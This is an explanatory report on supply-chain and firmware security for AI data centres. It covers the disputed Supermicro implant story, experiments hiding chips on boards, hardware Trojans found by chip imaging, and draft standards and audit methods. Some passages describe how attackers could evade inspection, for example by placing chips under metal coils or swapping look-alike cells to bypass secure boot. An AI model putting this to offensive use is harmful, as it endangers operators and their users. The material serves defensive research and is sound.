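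Supermicro (2021) quotes Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, calling Bloomberg's story "100 percent a lie", and the heads of the Department of Homeland Security and of US national intelligence saying they had seen no evidence for it. Hackett (2021) recalls in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions* that security experts disputed the technical details and one of Bloomberg's named sources disavowed the article. Bloomberg replied that its reporters and editors "thoroughly vet every story before publication", according to Business Insider.

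In February 2021 the same two journalists published a longer report, in which they said their first article had captured only part of a larger chain of events. Schneier (2021), in *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems*, quotes the report's main claim, which relied on 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials. These officials said that Supermicro had been under federal scrutiny for years, and that FBI agents had monitored the communications of a small group of its workers from about 2012. Data Center Dynamics lists two other incidents from the report. The Defense Department allegedly found in 2010 that thousands of its servers were sending network data to China, and Intel allegedly had a similar problem in 2014.

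Supermicro said the US government had never contacted it about any such investigation. This is weak evidence, since agents secretly monitoring a company's staff would be unlikely to tell the company. The US National Security Agency gave a more useful reply, saying it could not confirm that the incident Bloomberg described had ever occurred.

The second report also did little to support the first. Hackett notes that it did not develop the claims about Apple and Amazon, and quotes the security researcher Matt Tait, who objected to its "third- and fourth-hand sourcing". An investigation of Supermicro's employees, if there was one, would not prove that anyone had altered a board.

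### The audit, and the missing board

Supermicro commissioned an outside audit soon after the first report. *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards* (Menn, 2018) reports that the investigations firm Nardello & Co tested boards in current production and older versions sold to Apple and Amazon, and examined software and design files. The firm found no unauthorised components and no unauthorised outgoing signals.

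Supermicro (2018) told customers in a letter that the firm had tested a "representative sample", including the type of board pictured in Bloomberg's article. The letter does not give the number of boards, and it describes the work only as a thorough examination and a range of functional tests. The audit is therefore decent evidence against a widespread alteration, but weak evidence against an attack on a few selected customers.

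The security writer Bruce Schneier made a better argument. In *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018), he thought the attack plausible but did not believe it had happened, because if somebody had put malicious chips on large numbers of boards, a photograph of one would already have appeared. That argument has become stronger with time. It is less persuasive for a handful of boards, because investigators could have collected them all and kept them secret.

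Bloomberg's story about Apple and Amazon is probably wrong as told, though some smaller incident may lie behind it. Other facts that people cite don't settle the matter. CCDCOE's *SuperMicro supply chain breach (since 2010)* records that Supermicro moved its manufacturing out of China, but also that some US agencies kept buying its products, reportedly for unclassified work. Stanciuc's *Super Micro says two Taiwan staff detained in probe* (2026) describes a more recent investigation in Taiwan, but it concerns the alleged smuggling of AI servers to China, not implants.

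### Researchers who hid chips on boards

Hiding a chip on a circuit board is feasible, whether or not it happened at Supermicro. In *Threat from Hardware Trojans* (2024), the German research institute IHP describes experiments it carried out for the BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity office. The team hid extra chips under coils and capacitors on a laptop's motherboard, then tested whether an optical inspection on delivery could find them.

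The chips were barely noticeable under a microscope and hard to see on an X-ray, because the parts above them contained so many layers of metal. Solder points and extra conductor tracks could reveal a chip, but the chips were almost invisible when the team wired them with fine aluminium connections. BSI's *Analysis of Hardware Manipulations in Distributed Manufacturing Processes* includes an X-ray of a coil with one of the chips in place.

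Bloomberg's article directly inspired an experiment in which Kabin, Schaeffner and colleagues hid bare chips in parts of a circuit board and underneath a larger chip (*Stealth Attacks on PCBs*, 2024). They concluded that such changes are extremely hard to detect if the attacker works carefully. The hidden chips did not function, so the experiment did not test whether a chip in those places could do anything useful.

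Added chips do work in other settings. *FPIC* (2022) describes a collection of circuit-board images for training inspection software. It gives two examples of additions made after manufacture: modchips, which owners fit to video game consoles to get around the maker's restrictions, and a set of implants from an NSA catalogue.

Schneier's second objection was that there are easier and less obvious ways to get a back door into network equipment. For example, flaws in Supermicro's signature checks let an attacker with administrator access install altered BMC firmware without touching the board. An added chip makes more sense against an operator whose firmware checks are already good.

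### What each kind of check would notice

Suppose an added chip sits on the connection between the BMC and its flash memory, and changes a few instructions as they pass. The flash memory still contains the maker's code, so a technician who removed it and hashed its contents would get the correct reference value.

| Method | Would it reveal an added chip? | Every server or a sample? |
|---|---|---|
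| Hash comparison | Only if the chip alters the code that the scanner receives | Every server |
| Attestation | Only if the chip alters code before the root of trust measures it | Every server with the right hardware |
| Component inventory | Only if the chip identifies itself | Every server |
| Electrical fingerprinting | Possibly | Potentially every server |
| Optical inspection | Yes if it is visible, no if it is under another part | Every board, during assembly |
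| X-ray inspection | Often, but metal parts can hide it | Usually a sample |
| Network monitoring | Only if the chip causes unusual traffic | Every server |

What attestation can detect depends on where the security chip sits. Google's Titan, for instance, could detect a change made between the flash memory and Titan, but not one made between Titan and the main processor. An implant on a network connection might never alter the firmware, in which case the firmware measurements would still be correct.

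Inventory checks, such as a platform certificate or Eclypsium's monitoring of PCIe devices, could expose an unexpected card but not a chip that never identifies itself to the system.

**Electrical fingerprinting** works because an added chip changes the board's circuits even when it says nothing about itself. *PDNPulse* (2022), a research system, measures the impedance of the network that carries power around a board. Impedance is the opposition to an alternating current, and it varies with the current's frequency. An added chip gives the current another path. If the board's impedance is $Z_b$ and the chip's is $Z_c$, the new value is

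$$Z = \frac{Z_b Z_c}{Z_b + Z_c}$$

If both are plain resistances and $Z_b$ is 1 ohm, a chip of 100 ohms lowers the total by about 1%, while a chip of 10,000 ohms lowers it by only 0.01%. An attacker would therefore choose the smallest chip that works. The detector also has to allow for variation in the parts on healthy boards. In simulations, *PDNPulse* still performed well when this variation was as much as 20% in either direction. However, its experiments used custom boards and small Arduino boards, which are much simpler than an AI server's motherboard.

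Sepio's electrical identification works on connected devices. A chip soldered to the motherboard is not a separate device, so Sepio's method would probably miss it unless the chip disturbed a connection that the product measures.

Optical inspection is the cheapest way to check every board. A camera photographs the assembled board, and software compares the picture with the design or with a board known to be good. Cybord analyses such pictures, and Supermicro's 2018 letter lists automated optical inspection among the company's factory checks, along with visual, electrical and functional tests.

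The comparison would miss the extra chip if an attacker had also changed the design file, because the chip would then look like an ordinary part. Nardello was therefore sensible to examine the design files as well. A factory photograph also cannot reveal a chip added during shipping. To detect one, the buyer needs to photograph the board again on delivery and compare the pictures with the maker's.

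**X-ray inspection** can show what is under a component, because different materials absorb different amounts of radiation. The German experiments found that it works better for a chip under a plastic part than for one under a metal coil. Someone also has to interpret the image of a crowded board, so an operator would normally X-ray only a sample of servers or a server already under suspicion.

**Network monitoring** doesn't depend on where the chip is or how well it is hidden. The Defense Department's alleged discovery in 2010, of servers sending data to China, was of this kind. But an implant could stay silent for months or hide its messages in the server's normal traffic. One that only shut the server down or corrupted its calculations might send nothing at all. If an operator blocked BMCs from the internet altogether, an implant in a BMC would have a harder time receiving instructions,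 and any attempt to connect would stand out.

### Inspecting 300 boards out of 10,000

Suppose an attacker has altered 10 boards in a delivery of 10,000. The buyer picks 300 at random and inspects them perfectly. Each altered board has a 3% chance of being in the sample, so the chance of finding at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.03)^{10} \approx 26\%$$

The attacker would escape detection about three times in four. The buyer would have to inspect about 2,600 boards to have a 95% chance of finding an altered one. If inspection detected only half of the altered boards examined, the original sample of 300 would reveal the tampering 14% of the time.

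If the attacker had instead altered 1,000 of the 10,000 boards, a random sample of only 30 would include at least one altered board about 96% of the time. Similarly, a modest sample in Supermicro's audit would probably have exposed a change to a tenth of its boards, but could easily have missed a few altered boards intended for one customer.

A weak check on every board can also be more likely to find tampering than a perfect check on a few. If a factory camera photographed all 10,000 boards and had a 30% chance of detecting each altered one, it would catch at least one of the ten about 97% of the time, assuming the chances are independent. But if the attacker hid every chip under the same coil, the camera would probably miss all ten for the same reason.

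### Changes inside a chip

An attacker could alter one of the board's existing chips instead of adding a new one. Most chip designers send their designs to an outside factory, where somebody could change the circuits before production. Engineers call such a change a hardware Trojan. A photograph of the board would show the right chip in the right place, and a firmware hash would still match.

*Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2023) said that nobody had reported a hardware Trojan in the wild, and that the industry had no formal process for ensuring that chips were trustworthy throughout the supply chain. This was still unfinished work in January 2026, when participants at a workshop named verifiable components among their priorities, according to NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards*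 (2026).

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023) reports the best public test of whether an inspector could find such a change. The test used four chips from successive manufacturing generations, known as 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm), where a smaller number means finer circuits. Each chip contained hundreds of thousands of standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that perform individual logical operations.

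Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes how one team changed the chips' design files because it could not alter the finished chips. It made ten changes for each chip, adding four cells and replacing six. The other team then had to find the differences between the files and the real chips without knowing where they were.

To photograph the cells, the researchers ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip until they reached the lowest layer of circuits. They took thousands of pictures with an electron microscope, joined them together and lined them up with the design. Software then looked for cells where the design had only filler, and for cells that did not resemble others of the same type. Puschner and colleagues give these results:

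| Generation | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the 28 nm chip, which had the finest circuits. Dust and debris caused many of the false alarms, and on that chip a single speck could cover a whole row of cells.

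The method suits data centres poorly because it leaves the chip unusable and requires the design files, which a company like NVIDIA would not normally give its customers. It also assumes that the original design is clean. The researchers took 36 hours to image slightly less than one square millimetre of the 28 nm chip. At that rate, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image an NVIDIA H100, which covers about 814 square millimetres and has finer circuits.

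Destroying the chip is less of a problem if the attacker changed the design file or the masks, the stencils that print the circuits. Every chip made from those masks would contain the change, so one sample could reveal it. The method is much weaker against an attacker who swaps a few finished chips later. Chips can also be imaged without destroying them, but the method described in USC Viterbi's *Groundbreaking Method Detects Defective Computer Chips* (2019) uses X-rays from a synchrotron, a type of particle accelerator.

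*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same pictures with improved software and found all 40 changes, including the three that the original team had missed. But those changes were random, and a knowledgeable attacker would choose cells that look alike. In the 28 nm chip, Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells that did different jobs but had identical patterns of visible connections. Most of these pairs were opposites, such as a cell that passes on its input and one that reverses it. Dorschel and colleagues expect the problem to get worse in newer generations of chips.

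They then altered the 28 nm design of a small open-source processor by swapping just two cells. The altered processor would run every program with full privileges, so an attacker could bypass secure boot and firmware integrity checks. They never manufactured it, and this simple version would be obvious as soon as an ordinary program managed to do something forbidden. A change activated only by a secret trigger would be harder to notice in testing but would need more cells.

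As a defence, Dorschel and colleagues redesigned the 28 nm processor without the nine types of cell that made up the five pairs, which increased its area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the banned cells, but it would no longer resemble the cell it replaced. The chip's designer must choose this defence before production, and an operator buying finished servers can only ask whether the designer did so.

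## The emerging standards for AI data centres

None of the main US documents on securing AI data centres requires an operator to buy a firmware monitoring service. They call, mostly in general terms, for things that a monitoring service can help with, such as evidence that a machine started with the right firmware. An operator could also meet these provisions with the hardware makers' tools or with software it writes itself.

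Most of these documents are recent, and the two most relevant are still drafts. The Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, surveyed the most widely used security standards for gaps that matter to AI data centres. It lists hardware and firmware exploitation among the events with serious consequences for the economy and national security. Guo and Tomlinson conclude that AI data centres still lack established standards of their own.

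### NIST's draft on AI data centres

Guo and Tomlinson wrote the draft Special Publication 800-239 for NIST's Information Technology Laboratory and Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). They place firmware integrity "among the most significant threats to AI data center security". Their examples include network cards, GPUs and storage controllers as well as UEFI and the BMC.

The draft gives much less space to remedies than to threats. Its main remedies for firmware are hardware roots of trust and confidential computing. Guo and Tomlinson describe a root of trust as immutable and effective against attacks on firmware. This is too optimistic as a general rule, because the root of trust on one Supermicro board checked only the bootloader, and the DGX B300's root-of-trust chips run firmware that NVIDIA updates. The draft explains how a BMC can change start-up settings and install firmware,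 but offers no remedy specific to the BMC.

NIST's draft also recommends "zero trust", which requires every user and device to prove its identity continuously, even inside the operator's own network. The Open Compute Project had already described how this could work for firmware, in more detail than NIST's draft does. A root of trust on the motherboard collects measurements from every device in the server and compares them with a policy. The server as a whole then usually has to attest to an outside management system before it can reach critical resources on the network.

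The draft's guidance on monitoring mostly concerns people and data. It recommends recording users' queries and watching who has access to models. It comes closest to firmware monitoring when it notes that the hardware, firmware and drivers of AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) often lack sufficient monitoring. It also recommends "verification-by-design", which includes continuous monitoring and compliance results. An operator would still have to decide which firmware to measure, how often, against whose reference values, and what to do with a server that fails.

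Guo and Tomlinson criticise audits that rely on "point-in-time snapshots", but they are discussing records of data, such as where training data came from and who has handled it. The argument is weaker for firmware, which legitimately changes only a few times a year. It still has some force, because an audit in January would miss an implant that arrived in February.

The draft lists threats to the hardware supply chain but leaves the supply chain itself to a separate initiative. This division is awkward because the draft covers comparing a GPU's measurement with NVIDIA's reference value, and that comparison is worth little without knowing whether anyone tampered with the GPU or the firmware before NVIDIA published the value, which is a supply-chain question.

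Actual requirements will probably come later. NIST intends to draw on SP 800-234, its security overlay for high-performance computing, the supercomputing that scientists use for large simulations. The overlay adapts 60 controls from SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue, to these systems. It starts from the catalogue's moderate baseline, which calls for tools that detect unauthorised changes to firmware but leaves the choice of tools to the operator.

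Eclypsium interprets the SP 800-53 catalogue as applying to firmware very broadly. One of its examples, AC-4, controls where information may flow, and the passage Eclypsium quotes concerns the firmware of devices that filter or inspect traffic. Other controls deal with firmware directly.

The comment period on the draft of SP 800-239 closed on 25 September 2026. No revised version seems to have appeared since, and the final version could differ considerably from the draft. SP 800-239 is voluntary for private companies. The wider work is under way, as a NIST workshop agenda lists a talk by Tomlinson on a standard framework for AI data centre security (NIST, 2026).

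### What the US defence law requires

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), part of the annual defence authorisation act, orders the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for the AI systems that the department acquires. The framework must cover counterfeit parts, tampering and continuous monitoring, among other things. It must also include "an evaluation of commercially available platforms for continuous monitoring and assessment", which is the closest that any of these documents comes to a commercial service.

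An evaluation could conclude that none of the platforms is worth buying. The section also never mentions firmware. Its definition of the technology to protect lists source code, model weights, training data, evaluation software and "all associated components". That last phrase presumably covers hardware, since the section mentions counterfeit parts elsewhere. But a product that monitors a model's answers would fit the clause at least as well as one that inspects UEFI firmware.

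The section could eventually affect many companies. The Secretary must change the department's purchasing rules, or take similar action, so that contractors follow the framework when they develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department. The strictest tier should give protection similar to that given to national security systems. The Secretary must also weigh the benefits of these requirements against slower AI development.

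The definition of a contractor covers companies that have their own agreement with the department, so it may not cover a cloud company that only rents servers to such a contractor. The contractor would then have to include the requirements in its rental agreement.

The U.S. Congress set no deadline in the section for finishing the framework. It required only a progress update to the congressional defence committees by 16 June 2026, 180 days after enactment. The section does not require the department to publish that update.

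### SL5: requirements for resisting a state attacker

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is much more detailed. It is a draft by the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the participants include chip providers, data centre operators and decision-makers from AI laboratories.

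Security Level 5 is the top level of a scale set out in a 2024 report by RAND, a research institute. It is meant to resist a state's highest-priority operations, which might involve 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The task force wants AI laboratories to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

Like SP 800-234, the draft is an overlay on the SP 800-53 catalogue. Its main firmware requirements apply to the accelerators that handle the most sensitive models:

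- The chip accepts only firmware signed by its manufacturer, even if an intruder controls the server.
- It records measurements as it starts and signs them for a remote verifier.
- Chips authenticate each other before exchanging data, without relying on the server.
- The operator tests a sample before acceptance to confirm that attestation works and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware.
- The operator verifies attestation continuously and keeps a log that would reveal tampering.

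The draft also calls for physical inspection of critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays and electrical tests.

The acceptance test is better than trusting the specification, but it needs to be stricter. The Supermicro BMCs that accepted altered firmware with a genuine signature might well have passed this test by rejecting a file with no signature. A better test would also change one harmless byte in each region of signed firmware in turn and confirm that the chip rejects every altered version.

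For parts other than accelerators, Thiergart and colleagues refer operators to existing frameworks, including CNSSI 1253, a US government standard for national security systems. An operator that read only the SL5 draft would therefore find little about the BMC.

An SL5 network has no connection to the outside world, so an operator could not use the cloud version of Eclypsium's service, NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service or NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence portal. The operator would have to run the verifier on its own premises and bring in reference values, security notices and lists of revoked certificates through an isolated screening area. If it updated the revocation lists once a week, it might accept a revoked certificate for up to a week.

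A scanner would also be hard to justify on the most sensitive servers. The draft allows only minimal, tested and signed software on these servers, and a kernel driver from an outside company adds a lot of privileged code. Signed measurements from the hardware fit these rules much better.

Suitable hardware may not arrive in time. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation and code verification on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depend on the main processor's protected environment, and that commercial designs don't cover physical attacks. *TEE.fail* was such an attack, and an attacker with $1 billion could easily afford the equipment for it. Laboratories that want better chips have to persuade the makers to change the designs before they are final.

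Less demanding standards may matter to more operators. NIST's workshop agenda includes a RAND talk on a standard for SL3, two levels below SL5. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that NIST and CAISI write tiered voluntary standards, with the top two tiers based on SL4 and SL5. The proposal focuses on protecting AI systems from alteration, which is closer to the purpose of firmware monitoring than preventing the theft of model weights is.

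### What AI companies have said

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) called for GPUs that can prove cryptographically that they are genuine and unmodified, which NVIDIA's attestation now largely provides. It also called for encrypting model weights so that only authorised GPUs could decrypt them. The proposal describes what OpenAI wanted the industry to build, so it is not evidence of what the company checks on its own servers.

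Anthropic's published commitments have concentrated on preventing the theft of model weights. In May 2025 it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards, a stricter set of protections for more capable models. It said these included requiring two people to authorise access to the weights and limiting how fast data could leave the systems that held them. The data limit would still help if an implant got past every firmware check, unless the implant was in the equipment that enforces the limit, but it would not stop an implant from changing a model's answers.

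Thiergart and colleagues thank OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, among others, for contributing to the SL5 draft, but add that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it. Their involvement shows that people with the relevant jobs take the subject seriously, but a customer would learn more from knowing which parts of a cluster each company measures, how often, and how many checks have failed.

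### Arguing that a cluster runs only approved firmware

An assurance case is a structured argument that divides a claim into smaller ones and gives the evidence for each. The table shows how an operator might argue that a training cluster runs only approved firmware. The time limits are suggestions, since neither NIST's draft nor the SL5 draft sets any for firmware evidence.

| What must be true | Evidence | Who produces it | How old it may be | What rests on trust |
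|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inventory includes every device with firmware | Signed parts lists, network scans, physical counts | Server maker and operator | Updated after every repair | Nobody has added a part that hides itself |
| Each device is the one on record | A reply to a random number, signed with the device's own key | The device, checked by the operator | Minutes, whenever the server joins the network | The maker kept its keys safe |
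| The approved list contains only sound firmware | Reference values, security notices, outside reviews | Makers and review laboratories | One day for security notices | The maker's build process, and the absence of undiscovered flaws |
| Each device started with firmware on the list | Signed measurements or a copy of the code | The device or a scanner | Since the last start | The root of trust measured everything that matters |
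| Nothing has changed since | Write-protection settings, update logs, new measurements | The operator's monitoring | One day | Code in memory still matches the stored copy |
| A device that fails the check does no work | Network rules, records of past failures | Operator | Tested every few months | Administrators have made no quiet exceptions |

Keeping an accurate inventory of a large cluster is difficult because the hardware changes constantly. Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly. At one replacement an hour, technicians would update the inventory 8,760 times a year, and each new part would need its own acceptance check.

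The operator also has to decide what counts as firmware. The Open Compute Project's secure boot specification covers all the changeable firmware in a system's devices, down to small microcontrollers. The CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra specification requires a chip to record its configuration settings as well as its code.

The fourth row causes the most difficulty because the evidence varies so much between parts. Suppose the eight GPUs and two DPUs in a DGX B300 can supply signed measurements, but the operator has only a reported version number for each of the other 32 of its 42 main devices. In a cluster of 2,500 servers, the operator would then be relying on 80,000 devices to report their own firmware versions correctly. Some of the network cards and drives can probably supply stronger evidence, so the real number may be lower, but an operator should work it out before making the claim.

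A fresh attestation report can contain old hashes, so it is easy to misjudge when the firmware was measured. SL5's "continuous attestation verification" therefore needs hardware that takes new measurements, or at least a good reason to believe that nobody can change the firmware after start-up.

Then there is the word "only", which makes the claim false if a single device is running something else. Suppose the operator has evidence that makes it 99.999% sure of each of the 105,000 devices. If the devices were independent, the chance that all of them were clean would be

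$$0.99999^{105{,}000} \approx 35\%$$

Real devices aren't independent, because thousands run the same firmware and one bad release could affect them all. But the calculation shows how much evidence the claim needs, even when the evidence for each device looks excellent.

An honest operator might make a narrower claim: "Every GPU and DPU in this cluster started with firmware on our list of 1 October, and every other device reports an approved version." This is less impressive, but somebody could check it, and customers could see from it exactly which devices the operator is taking on trust.

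### Owning the servers or renting them

A company that owns its cluster can produce most of this evidence itself. It can inspect servers on delivery, choose which firmware to approve, connect its verifier to the BMCs and keep any server that fails verification off the network. A very large buyer can also influence the hardware, as Google did with its Titan chip. The Open Compute Project's attestation specification (2020) requires makers to state how a device conforms, so buyers can ask for that statement.

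This independence is expensive, because the company needs people who understand the checks for every kind of part. No other customer uses the company's verifier, so a mistake in it could go unnoticed for years. The company still depends on the parts' makers for its reference values.

Another AI company might rent whole servers and buy a monitoring service to run on them. It could install the scanner, request signed measurements from the GPUs and, in most cases, copy the UEFI code. It would usually have much less access to the BMCs, network switches and power equipment, which the cloud company manages. Moore sensibly advises blocking the connection between a rented server and its BMC, but doing so reduces the tenant's access further.

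The tenant of a rented server controls its operating system, so the cloud company can't run a scanner there without the tenant's agreement. During a three-month rental, the company may have to rely on what the BMC and other devices report over the network. The tenant can inspect UEFI and the cloud company can query the BMC, but unless they share their results, neither has complete information about the server.

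A tenant that rents only a virtual machine can verify even less. Confidential computing lets it check the processor, the GPUs assigned to it and the software in its virtual machine, but it depends on the cloud company for everything else.

Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in shared data centres, where the users, the owner of the model and the operator each need protection from the others. A contract can settle some of this by assigning the work:

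| Task | Data centre operator | Tenant | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check new and repaired hardware | Compares each server with the maker's records | Requests the results for its own servers | Compares some records with the actual machines |
| Approve firmware | Maintains the list and installs updates | Agrees how quickly urgent fixes must arrive | Compares the list with makers' security notices |
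| Collect measurements | BMCs, switches and other shared equipment | GPUs, and UEFI on whole servers | Requests fresh reports from both |
| Deal with a failure | Isolates the server and keeps the evidence | Moves its work and replaces exposed passwords | Follows old alerts through to their resolution |
| Prepare a server for the next tenant | Reinstalls the BMC firmware, then scans | Takes its own baseline on arrival | Tests whether a harmless change survives |

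The test in the last row repeats the Cloudborne experiment as a routine check, and an auditor would need the operator's permission to run it. It is probably the most useful of these tests to a tenant, because it checks something that the tenant cannot see and that has gone wrong before.

The contract should also say what the operator and tenant must tell each other. If a technician replaces a GPU and the operator doesn't tell the tenant, the tenant's next check will find an unfamiliar certificate and raise an alarm. If the tenant finds an unknown file in UEFI, the operator needs to know before giving the server to anyone else.

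### What an outsider could verify

An auditor can check the GPUs without relying on the operator's dashboard. It can send them its own random numbers, collect the signed reports and compare them with NVIDIA's reference values on its own computer. A cluster of 20,000 GPUs would return 20,000 reports with 64 measurement records each, or 1.28 million records, which a program can easily check. The auditor should also count the different certificates, because each GPU must have its own.

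The reports do not prove that the GPUs are in the building. An auditor on site could switch off one rack during maintenance and check whether exactly the expected GPUs stop responding. This would expose an intruder who was forwarding requests to healthy GPUs elsewhere, but not a dishonest operator, who could switch off the distant GPUs at the same moment.

The auditor can also test whether a failed check has any effect. It could ask the operator to connect a spare server running genuine firmware that is no longer on the approved list. If the server joins the cluster and starts work, the list is not being enforced. The test takes little effort, needs no malicious code, and gives the auditor more evidence than a written policy would.

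A customer who sends questions to an AI model over the internet can verify very little unless the AI company provides attestation for the servers that process the questions and a way to check that the customer's data goes only to those servers. Even then, the attestation would cover the processor, the GPUs and the software they attest to, but not the BMC or power supplies. Most customers will rely on an auditor's report, so its date and the list of components it covers matter more than its overall verdict.

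Even a well-equipped auditor cannot read NVIDIA's closed firmware without NVIDIA's cooperation, copy the code from many current BMCs, or confirm that every server is free of hidden chips.

The SL5 draft leaves the auditor's role uncertain. It lets the operator's own chief security officer or site security manager approve a facility's physical security, which a government accreditor would normally do. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether this kind of self-certification provides meaningful assurance. The same doubt applies more strongly to firmware, because a visitor can't inspect it by eye as they could a wall.
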